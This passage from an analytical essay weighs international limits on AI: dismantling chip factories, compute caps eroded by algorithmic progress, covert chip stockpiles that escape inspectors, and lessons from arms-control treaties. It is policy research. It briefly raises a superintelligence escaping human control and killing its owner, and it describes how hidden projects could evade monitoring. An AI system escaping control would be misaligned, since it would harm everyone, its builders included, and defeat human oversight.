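| Chip factories but no chips | Make chips, then train | 10 to 12 months |
| EUV machines but no factories | Build a factory, make chips, then train | About 4½ years |
| None of these | Recreate the machines first | Perhaps more than a decade |

The last row is a guess based on the first attempt. ASML shipped its first demonstration EUV machines in 2006, and chipmakers did not use EUV for mass production until about 2018. A second attempt would probably go faster, since the method is now known to work.

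Destroying the chips alone would gain little time against a government that controlled factories, because it could make new chips in about six months. Nearly all the long delay comes from losing the factories and their machines. In the table, only the cases without factories meet the target of two to three years.

The factory figure could be too low, because TSMC had decades of experience and could buy every machine it needed. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature. The figure could also be too high, because a desperate government might settle for older machines and slower chips. Fithian says China can already build the second-best type of lithography machine, though it still needs some foreign components.

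A violator might also need more than one training run. If the permitted models were far from dangerous, it would have to develop several generations of new ones, which would take longer even for a country with chips. *AI breakout time* therefore suggests deleting the weights of GPT-6 and of Anthropic's strongest models, so that everyone would start from weaker models. The time gained would be limited because people would still have copies of the downloadable models, which the paper estimates are six to eight months behind the leaders.

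If chip production continues, breakout time can shrink even if everyone complies. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which the time needed to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of a pause to under six after two years of compliance. Switching the chips off would not remove this danger. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites a warning from the AI Futures Project that computing power left unused under an agreement could make progress very fast once the agreement ended.

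Fithian, the philosopher Wesley Holliday and other researchers proposed a less destructive plan in October 2026. For about ten years, factories would make chips that can run AI models but are of no practical use for training them. Inspectors would register and monitor the older chips, which leave a long trail of sales and tax records. This would cost far less than Krueger's plan because people could keep using existing models. But the factories would survive, so a government that controlled one could go back to making ordinary AI chips and, on the figures above, finish a model in about a year, or longer if it first had to re-equip the factory.

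### The chips that nobody finds

Kokotajlo thinks dismantling might be as good as Plan A, or better, but he worries about hidden chips. In his example, it is 2040 and people have learned to live without computers. Negotiations over how to restart AI drag on. Meanwhile, a secret project with 100,000 chips has found algorithms that need 10 to 100 times less computation than those of 2030, and it is a few years away from fully automating AI research. Its chips would matter much more than they would under Plan A, because nobody else would have nearly as many.

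A buyback and a search of known data centres could remove the great majority of the world's AI chips and still miss a stock of 100,000, which is close to the number Fithian thinks trained Astra.

However, dismantling would hinder the secret project. Its chips would wear out, and it could not easily replace them, because *How to Catch a GPU* judges that covert factories cannot make frontier AI chips today. It would also have to improve its algorithms without help from a large outside industry. Kokotajlo himself says it isn't obvious how such a contest would end. His objection is strongest if governments destroy the declared chips and then relax their vigilance. The project would be much harder if they kept searching and also restricted research, but they would need to do both for decades.

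Even a small stock of leftover chips could keep existing models running. Barnett points out that a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on only a few. Governments could therefore make frontier training impossible long before they could stop people from using a downloaded model.

### What everyone else would lose

Krueger thinks consumers would give up little besides AI, because phones and laptops have not improved much recently. This is doubtful, because closing the most advanced factories would mainly hurt customers who have nothing to do with AI. The research group Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and fast memory, but only about 12% of the output of advanced logic, the part of a chip that calculates. Most of the remaining logic went into other products, including phones and computers.

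One reader asked whether Krueger meant to shut TSMC completely, since he seemed to expect people to go on buying phones and laptops. Production of those devices could continue if he closed only the packaging and memory lines that AI companies use. But a violator would then have to rebuild only those lines, which would probably take less time than rebuilding a whole factory and so shorten the breakout time.

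Another critic feared that society would lose its ability to advance technologically. That seems exaggerated if governments remove only the newest equipment, EUV machines, because manufacturers made the phones and laptops of 2016 without them. But the older machines can also make AI chips, including the A100, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2020. Governments would have to either restrict the older machines too, which would hurt everyone else much more, or accept that manufacturers could still make slower AI chips.

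The world would also lose most of the benefits of existing AI. Barnett would let people keep using today's models under a cap on training, and he treats disconnecting the chips as a last resort if countries don't trust the monitoring. People who hope these models will speed up medical research have the same reason to prefer a milder limit.

### The politics that Krueger sets aside

In *On the political feasibility of stopping AI*, Krueger expects the public to go quickly from caring too little to do anything substantial to being so alarmed that getting rid of advanced AI chips seems moderate. He also thinks people would trust a simple ban more than a technical scheme that only experts understand.

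Some of his readers were unconvinced. One wrote that AI appears to be the only healthy part of the American economy, and that those in power see it as their one chance to recover their prestige. Another, who had just spoken to congressional offices in Washington, was more hopeful. This reader said that most politicians don't want to risk extinction either, but need to know that voters will support them if they speak out.

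Current bills would do much less. Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* (2026) describes a draft bill from his campaign group, ControlAI, that would prohibit superintelligence but allow other AI development to continue. He also welcomes a British bill and an American proposal to ban superintelligence. If legislators hesitate over a ban that lets the industry keep operating, they are unlikely to buy the industry out and close it.

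The most important companies in the AI chip supply chain are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and Germany, so the US and its partners could close much of it without China's consent. But they would also lose the most, and if the Chinese chipmaker SMIC stayed open, China might end up with the best chips still in production. Krueger considers the United States the main obstacle, because it is far ahead in AI and is racing to build superintelligence.

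The plan would probably work less well the longer governments waited, because companies would have sold more chips by then, and sold chips are harder to track than new ones. Barnett adds that governments that expected a ban might stockpile chips beforehand. One forecaster used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect of a freeze on computing growth. In the model, AI automated coding in 2030 without a freeze, and in 2039 if the computing available for experiments and training stopped growing at the start of 2027. The forecaster warned that the result depends heavily on the starting date, because a freeze on growth leaves every existing chip in place.

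## How quickly a fixed limit weakens

A legal limit of 10²⁴ or 10²⁷ FLOP allows more capable models every year. Algorithmic efficiency, the capability achieved with a given amount of computation, rises as researchers find better training methods and data. Chips also get cheaper, so more people can afford to reach the limit or to exceed it in secret.

Suppose the law sets a cap C and efficiency grows by a factor g each year. After t years, a developer who obeys the cap can train a model as good as one that would have taken

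C × gᵗ

If algorithms become g times as efficient each year, a cap of C FLOP has an effective computation of C × gᵗ after t years, meaning it allows what would have needed C × gᵗ FLOP at the start. With g = 3, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is equivalent to 3 × 10²⁴ after one year and 9 × 10²⁴ after two. A capability that first needed 100 times the cap comes within it when gᵗ = 100, or after t = ln(100) / ln(g) years.

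| Yearly growth in efficiency (g) | Years until 100 times the cap fits within it |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 1.5 |
| 60 | 1.1 |
| 200 | 0.9 |

A hundredfold gap is realistic, because the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example would need 120 times the computation the draft treaty allows. Smaller gaps close sooner. DeepSeek-V3 used three times the limit, so at g = 3 a developer could legally train an equally capable model after one year. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, says that a limit on training computation "will not pause AI development", even if the limit is below what developers commonly use.

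### Why the estimates run from 3 to 60

The standard estimate, from a 2024 paper led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, is that the computation needed for a given capability fell about threefold each year from 2012 to 2023. It covers only pretraining. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this estimate with two others. Amodei guessed in 2025 that the rate was about fourfold a year, and a study of open models' prices, adjusted for cheaper hardware, found about threefold. At these rates, the computation needed halves every six to eight months.

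Researchers extending such estimates soon run out of usable tests, because the best models get nearly everything right on the old ones and weak models get nothing right on the new ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. A model's expected score depends on its capability minus the test's difficulty. The score is 50% when the two are equal and rises along an S-shaped curve as capability exceeds difficulty. The paper's estimates of algorithmic efficiency are higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the yearly gain at several times, possibly ten times or more, so a factor of 6 is a reasonable middle value.

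The figure of 60 comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where the draft treaty was also written. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the stages of training after pretraining. For each level on a capability index, the author drew a line through the models that had reached it with less computation than any before them. The median line implies a 16-fold gain in efficiency each year. The author's preferred average, which weights some levels more than others by personal judgement, implies about 60. For the following year the author expected roughly 20, with an 80% chance that the true figure would lie between 2 and 200. Of these three estimates, 60 is the highest, and 20 is a better summary of what the author believes.

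Part of the difference comes from what each study counts. In the LessWrong discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a reader thought it plausible that the computation needed to reach a given test score falls 16- to 26-fold a year. But the reader thought this overstated algorithmic progress, because developers tune newer models to the tests and test questions leak into the training data. Newer models have also learned to reason at length, so they use more computation on each answer and may need less in training. The author replied that reasoning counts as algorithmic progress, as the transformer did. For a cap that counts only training, the author is right, because the cap allows the better model either way. Tuning to tests is different because it raises scores without making a model more capable.

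MIRI also measures catching up, which means reaching a level someone else has already reached. Latecomers can train their models on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. Hamamoto reports that the AI Futures Project expects slower American development to slow China too, partly because Chinese companies would have fewer strong models to distil. If everyone obeyed a cap, development would slow worldwide for the same reason. Developers could still distil the old models that remained in use, so new legal models might match today's best quite quickly, but going beyond them would probably take longer.

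Epoch AI warns that all these estimates rest on little data and doubtful assumptions, some of which could change a result by nearly a factor of ten. It adds that most of the progress may come from better data rather than better algorithms, which a ban on algorithmic research might not stop. The draft treaty would let inspectors see the data for any run above 10²² FLOP, but they would then have to decide what quality of text to prohibit.

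### Cheaper chips

If the price of computation falls 30% a year, as given earlier, a dollar buys about 1.43 times as much each year. The figures in *AI 2040* imply a similar fall of 25% a year. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, or $31,000 each, while in the plan's 2029 chapter, as Hamamoto describes it, 10,000 H100s' worth of computing costs about $100 million, or $10,000 each.

Cheaper chips make an illegal model easier to afford and to hide, though they don't make a legal one more capable. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, and the work a chip does per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. After five and a half years, new chips could do the same work on 10 megawatts. About 500 data centres around the world already have more capacity than that, so inspectors looking for unusual power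 use would have many innocent sites to rule out. However, only new chips bring this saving, so if inspectors register every chip at the factory, anyone cheating would have to use older chips that need more power.

### Lowering the cap every year

To keep the effective computation constant, regulators would have to divide the cap by g each year. At g = 3, a cap of 10²⁴ would fall to about 3.3 × 10²³ after one year and 1.1 × 10²³ after two. Eventually the cap would be so low that ordinary computers could exceed it.

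Suppose a home computer with a good graphics card sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second, a tenth of what the treaty's authors assume for an H100. Running all year, it performs about 3.2 × 10²¹ operations. If home computers also improve 1.43 times a year for the same money, the falling cap meets them after

t = ln(C / (3.2 × 10²¹)) / ln(1.43 × g)

years. From then on, one person could break the law by leaving a computer running for a year.

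| Yearly growth in efficiency (g) | Starting from the treaty's 10²⁴ | Starting from Aguirre's 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.0 years | 8.7 years |
| 6 | 2.7 years | 5.9 years |
| 20 | 1.7 years | 3.8 years |
| 60 | 1.3 years | 2.8 years |

The treaty's lower threshold of 10²² FLOP, where monitoring starts, would reach that point in under ten months even at g = 3. This helps explain why Scher and colleagues proposed a research ban that they dislike.

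Astral Codex Ten agrees that a deal between distrustful governments becomes impossible once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, because anyone could hide a few scattered supercomputers, but it expects this to take a few decades. A university with 100 H100s could perform about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations in a year. If a dangerous model would take 10²⁸ FLOP with today's methods, universities would close that gap in five and a half years at g = 3 and with chips getting cheaper. For the gap to last 25 years, algorithms and chips together could improve by only 38% a year, which is less than chips alone improve now. Nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model needs, but the estimate of "a few decades" assumes that governments will greatly slow both trends.

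Regulators would also have to guess g. If they lowered the cap threefold a year when g was actually 20, effective computation under the cap would still grow 6.7-fold a year, and the hundredfold gap would close in about two and a half years. If they lowered it 20-fold a year when g was actually 3, they would soon ban models that had been legal and harmless the year before.

Ho and colleagues built a single scale that rates models without assuming anything about the computation behind them, so a regulator could use it to check whether the best legal model was still improving and tighten the cap if it was. The best models have improved by about 0.55 points a year on this scale, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. But a single score can hide a model's particular strengths and weaknesses. Claude models, for example, did better than the scale predicted on a coding test and worse on a test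 that uses images. The scale is also least reliable for the newest, hardest tests, where few models have done well, and a regulator could rate only the models it knew about.

### How far research depends on computation

All these dates assume that efficiency keeps growing at its old rate under a cap, which is doubtful. Researchers find better methods largely by trying them, which takes chips. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argued that if the price of computation had never fallen, most of the clever algorithms would not exist. Published papers make an idea look tidy, but it came from a great deal of trial and error that nobody would have paid for at the old prices. When computing is scarce, people are also tempted to make small manual adjustments that don't last.

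Some of the best evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues. Earlier work had estimated that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or around 2.5 times a year. Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations of that period in small models and used published estimates for the rest, but these explained a gain of less than 100-fold. Most of the remaining gain came from the switch to the transformer, whose advantage over older designs grows with the size of the training run.

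Models trained under a low cap would therefore benefit from only part of each such advance. If small models gained less than 100-fold in eleven years, a cap might take eleven years or more to weaken as much as it does in four years in the first table. But the experiments were far smaller than anything the treaty would forbid, and MIRI's recent figures suggest faster weakening, since they come from models that achieved more with less compute.

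A rough calculation shows how much the dependence on experiments could matter. Suppose efficiency depends only on the total computation ever used for experiments, and that this total has grown by a factor of 4.5 a year, like the largest training runs, while efficiency has tripled each year. With growth that fast, the total so far equals only about eight months of use at today's rate. If use then stays flat for 4.2 years, the total grows to 7.3 times its current size and efficiency rises about fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in the first table.

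This is the most favourable case for a cap, but an ordinary cap would not produce it. The law would limit each training run, but companies could still buy more chips and run more experiments below the limit. To hold back g, governments would have to restrict the total computing available for research. Kokotajlo suggested something like this to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026. According to Hamamoto, Kokotajlo cited estimates that the leading companies use around half their computing for AI research, and proposed cutting that share to about 10%. By Plan A's rule that ten times the computing makes an intelligence explosion five times faster, this fivefold cut would slow research to about a third of its speed.

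AI models left running under a cap could undo some of that by speeding up algorithmic research. If they doubled its pace, g would rise from 3 to 9 and the 4.2 years would shrink to 2.1. A doubling is within METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times for the current speed-up at Anthropic, though the company has far more freedom to experiment than anyone would have under the treaty.

A research ban would make a cap last longer. Under Plan S, the complete halt in *AI 2040*, AI research becomes as taboo among computer scientists as human cloning is among biologists, and progress is at least ten times slower. At a tenth of the speed, the 4.2 years become 42, and even the 1.1 years at g = 60 become 11. How long a cap lasts therefore depends more on whether governments can slow research than on the number in the law.

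### The chips that inspectors miss

Plan A limits capability directly, so its limit does not weaken as methods improve. But better methods would still help a covert project. Astral Codex Ten reports an AI Futures Project estimate that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. A country that secretly used the remaining 1.5% would need "somewhere north of a decade" to bring about an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage.

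The main text of *AI 2040* gives a slightly different figure for the hidden share, no more than about 1%. In Hamamoto's description, the search starts with companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100s' worth of chips. Within a year it accounts for every company that holds more than 0.001% of the world's computing power. Officials can't trace about 1% of sales, mostly because smugglers kept no records of their customers or because the chips went out of service. Half of those chips later turn up in data centres spotted by satellite. Both governments offer cash and an amnesty for the rest.

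The plan's supplement on covert projects estimates the hidden share at between 0.1% and 1.4%, with 80% confidence, according to a passage a reader quotes under *Additional research for Plan A*. The estimate assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently and that China starts diverting chips one year before the deal. The share could be higher if China started earlier or if American officials were as overworked as they tend to be in practice.

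*How to Catch a GPU* offers an independent check. It traces 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced to the companies that own them. According to the paper, officials could probably trace much of the remainder, which would leave about a million, or 5%. This is more than three times the plan's 1.5%, but it is a rough upper bound based on today's information, before any compulsory declarations, inspections or amnesty.

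*AI 2040* estimates that the covert project would take until about 2044 to reach superintelligence. This baffled a LessWrong reader, because the pause takes full effect in 2030 and superintelligence would have arrived in 2031 if the race had continued, which leaves the project only about one year's work from the goal. The reader also pointed out that Plan A publishes nearly all AI research, so the covert project could read everyone else's discoveries.

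One of the plan's authors answered that the year's work belongs to an industry with vastly more chips. The world would have computing worth about 200 million H100s at the start of 2029, with about half of it doing AI research. The story gives the covert project 500,000. Plan A's own rule allows a rough test of this answer. If ten times fewer chips make the work five times slower, one year of work by 100 million chips would take a secret project this long:

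| Hidden chips (H100s' worth) | How many times fewer | Years needed | Years needed with methods ten times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 200 | 41 | 8 |
| 1.5 million | 67 | 19 | 4 |
| 3 million (1.5% of the total) | 33 | 12 | 2 |

The bottom row comes out at just over a decade, so the estimate is at least consistent with the plan's other assumptions. But it is fragile, as the last column shows. At g = 3, efficiency improves tenfold in about two years. If the covert project could read about such a gain in a published paper, or work it out for itself, even 500,000 chips might be enough within a decade. The middle row also matters because 1.5 million chips, three times the number in the story, is the supplement's median estimate of what a project might hide before anyone detects it.

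Plan A acknowledges that the estimate depends on holding back algorithmic progress, which is why it favors larger training runs. But another reader asked what would stop a secret project from reinventing the methods that everyone else had agreed to avoid. The same reader assumed that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly as many as one H100. On that assumption, 1.5 million H100s could already run more than a million minds if anyone knew how. A secret project would lack knowledge more than hardware, and nobody can say how long it would take to find that knowledge.

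*Additional research for Plan A* reports that members of the AI Futures Project had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. In the discussion there, one of the plan's authors says covert projects become much more worrying if the deal starts after AI has automated coding. In the plan, the deal starts in 2029, a year before AI automates coding. Kokotajlo told the Senate subcommittee that he saw about a 50% chance of AI automating the whole research process by the end of 2028. If that happened, a covert project would have its own AI researchers from the first day of a 2029 deal, and the estimate of more than a decade would no longer apply.

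## Limits on other technologies: which held and how they ended

Governments may abandon a limit on AI long before better methods make it useless. They have limited warships, nuclear missiles, biological weapons and Iran's uranium, and many forbid human cloning and gene editing that children would inherit. Some of these limits have lasted more than fifty years, and one fell apart in under four.

### Warships

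In 1922 Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty to end an expensive race to build battleships. The treaty allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns wider than 16 inches. Finke, whose paper on AI agreements surveys earlier treaties, considers this one relevant because it set numerical limits on ships that nobody had yet built.

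The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty had no inspectors. Governments told each other the main dimensions of their new ships and relied on naval attachés and spies for the rest. Battleship building mostly stopped for over a decade, but the navies competed in whatever the treaty left open. It limited the size of a cruiser to 10,000 tons without limiting the number, so they built many cruisers of that size, and Italy and Japan passed off heavier ones as legal. The United States and Japan also used an exception to turn unfinished battleships and battlecruisers into aircraft carriers, which later decided the Pacific war.

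Japan's navy resented its smaller share. Any member could end the treaty on or after 31 December 1936 by giving two years' notice, without stating a reason, and Japan gave notice in December 1934. In 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons. The limit had lasted nearly 15 years although every navy wanted bigger ships, and it ended openly, on the earliest date the treaty allowed.

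### Missiles

The United States and the Soviet Union signed START I in 1991. It limited each country to 6,000 long-range nuclear warheads, as the treaty counted them, and expired in 2009. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear* (2026) recounts that, of the two agreements that followed START I, START II never took effect and SORT had weaker monitoring.

New START replaced SORT in 2011. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, it allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, 74% fewer than START I allowed, on up to 700 deployed missiles and bombers. A third limit, of 800, covered launchers and bombers whether or not they were in use, so that neither side could keep a large reserve and suddenly load it.

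New START allowed the United States and Russia 18 short-notice inspections each a year. At a missile base, inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads, which were covered to hide their design. Every missile had its own identifier, and Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled one left the factory at Votkinsk. Proposals to register AI chips at the factory work in much the same way. The treaty's warhead count was partly a convention, though, because each bomber counted as one warhead even though it could carry 16 to 20. Sixty bombers able to carry up to 1,200 warheads therefore counted as 60.

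Covid stopped the inspections in 2020, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine disrupted them further. Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have slightly exceeded the limit on deployed warheads during parts of 2024.

New START allowed one extension, which the two governments had already used in 2021, two days before the deadline. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to observe the main limits for another year. President Trump called this a good idea, but his government never formally answered (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia's foreign minister said his country would stay within the limits as long as the United States did.

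American officials complained that New START left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and all of China's. NTI, an American group that works on nuclear risks, cites a Pentagon estimate that China has just over 600 warheads and will have 1,000 by 2030. China refuses to negotiate while its arsenal is so much smaller than the American and Russian ones. The three countries' presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that no negotiations have begun.

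### The spread of nuclear weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep nuclear weapons. All other members renounce them, get access to civilian nuclear power, and let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. About 190 states have joined. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons, though Israel does not admit it.

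In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. Inspections helped keep the number down, and so did American power. Allies such as Japan and West Germany had less need for their own bombs because the United States protected them, and it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to drop their weapons programmes.

Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it was a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors understood the programme's scale only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. North Korea announced in 1993 that it was leaving. The treaty requires three months' notice (Finke's appendix gives six), and North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it took effect. In 2003 it revived the old notice and claimed that it needed to wait only one more day. Many members still regard the withdrawal as invalid, but North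 Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) meet about every five years to review it. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* records that the 2026 conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed statement. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that, according to diplomats, the United States insisted on a passage criticising Iran, and Iran refused it.

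### Iran's uranium

The 2015 nuclear deal gave Iran relief from sanctions in return for limits on enriching uranium, which means increasing the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Iran could enrich uranium to 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% needed for a bomb, and keep no more than 300 kg of it. EEAS's *NUCLEAR AGREEMENT*, the European Union's official account, says the deal raised Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough material for one bomb, from about two months to at least a year.

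The Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) at a Glance* lists separate end dates for the limits. The limit on working centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, was to last 10 years, and the limits on enrichment and the stockpile were to last 15. Inspectors could watch centrifuge factories for 20 years and uranium mines for 25. The deal permanently banned some kinds of weapons research.

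The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, while Iran was still complying, and restored its own sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits in July 2019, three and a half years after they took effect. By December 2020 its breakout time was back to three or four months, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2021). The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% reached 275 kg in February 2025 and about 440 kg by June. By the IAEA's usual yardstick, that would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

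Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and a second war began in February 2026. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that inspectors had visited Iranian sites almost daily before the 2025 strikes and now cannot say where the uranium is. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that they have seen only the Bushehr power plant, in September 2026.

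Iran may now leave the NPT as well. Its members of parliament were debating withdrawal in November, according to the headline of Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). Kommersant's *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО* reports that withdrawal bills are ready for an urgent vote if Iran's leaders decide to leave.

### Biological weapons

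The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its 189 parties from developing, making or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused country may have a veto.

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. The United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and it had little interest in promoting a cheap weapon that poorer countries could copy.

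The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation, employed tens of thousands of people and studied anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and outsiders could not prove otherwise. A senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin, by then president of Russia, admitted the violation in 1992, 17 years after the ban took effect.

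No country has withdrawn from the convention, according to Finke. The United States still accuses Russia and North Korea of violating it. Russia accuses the United States of violating it in Ukrainian laboratories, a charge few other governments support.

### Cloned and gene-edited children

People who think AI can be stopped often mention human cloning. In *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, Sharpe (2025) uses past cases of restraint to argue that building AGI is a choice rather than inevitable, though he admits the analogies are imperfect.

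Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997. She was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. Many countries then banned human cloning, and in 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration against it. The United States has no federal law against human cloning. The main checks are clinic licences, ethics committees, and journals and funders that would refuse the work. Nobody has produced good evidence of a cloned baby, although Chinese scientists announced two cloned monkeys in 2018. Few people want a clone, and those who cannot conceive usually have other ways to become parents.

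More people might want to edit an embryo's genes, because doing so could prevent some inherited diseases and might one day make children healthier or cleverer. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited to resist HIV. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 countries banned starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. The restraint survived, but it may be weakening. In 2025 Preventive, an American start-up, announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe.

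### Do complete bans hold better than numerical limits?

| Limit | On-site checks | How long it held | Demand for what it forbade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | None | Nearly 15 years | High |
| START treaties | Regular inspections, except under SORT | 1994 to 2026 | High |
| NPT | IAEA inspections | Since 1970, with one withdrawal | High in some countries |
| Iran deal | Almost daily visits | 3½ years | High |
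| Biological Weapons Convention | None | Since 1975, with a huge secret violation | High in Moscow, low in Washington |
| Cloning and inherited editing | Clinic licences and ethics committees | Since the late 1990s, with one known case of editing | Low for cloning, rising for editing |

The bans in the table are still in force, and so is the NPT, which bans nuclear weapons for all but five of its members. The numerical limits have all ended. This fits Schelling's remark that "no gas" is easier to agree on than "some gas". Parties to a numerical limit also tend to demand a better number when the balance of power shifts, as Japan's navy did in 1934.

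But this comparison makes the bans look more successful than they were. Negotiators gave the numerical treaties end dates, or a date from which members could leave, while the Biological Weapons Convention has no end date, so the difference in length partly reflects what the parties agreed to at the start. A ban can also stay in force without working. The United States and Russia exceeded New START's limits slightly, if at all, whereas the Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention on an industrial scale. The world survived that violation because the Soviet Union never used the weapons in a war. A ban on superintelligence would fail completely if one party cheated as successfully.

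A treaty meant to last indefinitely can also end when a party openly withdraws. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against each other's missiles, and the United States left it in 2002.

### Does verification decide the outcome?

Comparing START with the Biological Weapons Convention suggests that inspections make large violations harder to hide. START inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads. Nobody had the right to demand entry to the Soviet Biopreparat laboratories under the Biological Weapons Convention, so one of the largest violations in the history of arms control went unproven for years.

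Verification can reveal secret cheating, but it can't keep a government from leaving an agreement it no longer wants. The Iran deal is strong evidence of this. The United States left even though inspectors had confirmed that Iran was complying. When they later reported that Iran was exceeding the limits, Iran continued. Japan's departure from the naval treaty and the expiry of New START were also public. Limits on human cloning have almost no international verification, yet nobody is known to have cloned a person.

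The Iranian case also shows how enforcing a limit by force can make it impossible to verify. Military attacks have twice followed IAEA findings, and Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover. After the bombing, Iran shut the inspectors out, and they lost track of the material they most needed to watch. The draft AI treaty would likewise let members bomb a violator's facilities. A government that expected this might refuse inspections from the start, because a list of its data centres would show attackers where to strike.

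### Does restraint last only where the prize is small?

Cloning and the ban on the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer both fit this claim well. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, compares the market for those chemicals, about $10 billion at the time of the ban, with Nvidia's stock-market value of $4 trillion. This overstates the gap because it compares yearly sales with a company's total value. Nvidia's sales were about $130 billion in the year to January 2025, or 13 times the chemicals market. But that counts only one company, and investors expect AI to earn far more in future.

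The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best counterexample. Nuclear weapons offer a great military advantage, and several dozen countries could probably build them, yet almost all have declined for more than half a century. But these countries got benefits in return, including civilian nuclear power and, in many cases, an ally's protection. The five states that already had the bomb gave up much less. That arrangement is harder to copy with AI, because a treaty that let the leading countries continue development would permit the danger it was meant to prevent.

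Rival states can also value the same technology differently. Nixon gave up germ weapons without waiting for other countries, while Soviet leaders considered them worth a vast secret programme. Carl Shulman, replying to Sharpe, opposes giving up important weapons unilaterally. He favours international cuts in nuclear weapons, but he thinks that if NATO alone destroyed all of its own, Russia and China could use theirs to extort it. He similarly opposes an American AI pause without China, because it would narrow the American lead and leave less time for safety work later.

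Scher points out other differences between AI and the subjects of older treaties. Private companies build AI, whereas governments own nuclear weapons. The most useful models are also the most dangerous, and not everybody yet sees the danger. One difference favours restraint, because a nuclear weapon helps its owner against a rival, whereas a superintelligence that escaped human control would kill its owner too. Another commenter on Sharpe's post concludes that companies disagree about how large the risk is and are not really trapped in a race, since their founders and staff would die along with everyone else.

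But in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, teams still skimp on safety to win, even though a disaster would harm them all. A government that thinks it can control a superintelligence will still see a reason to build one.

### What would have to happen before a limit was lifted

Finke found no earlier treaty that stated which achievement would end it. The treaties mostly covered what happens when a member wants to leave before the problem is solved. He looks for a "relaxation condition" for AI, an event after which the parties may raise the limit. He assumes NATO's members and China have agreed on a compute cap and cannot switch off one another's chips.

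He judges each condition by four criteria:

- **Accuracy:** it should be met only when the risks really have been dealt with, even if companies try to satisfy it on paper.
- **Verifiability:** everyone should be able to tell whether it has been met.
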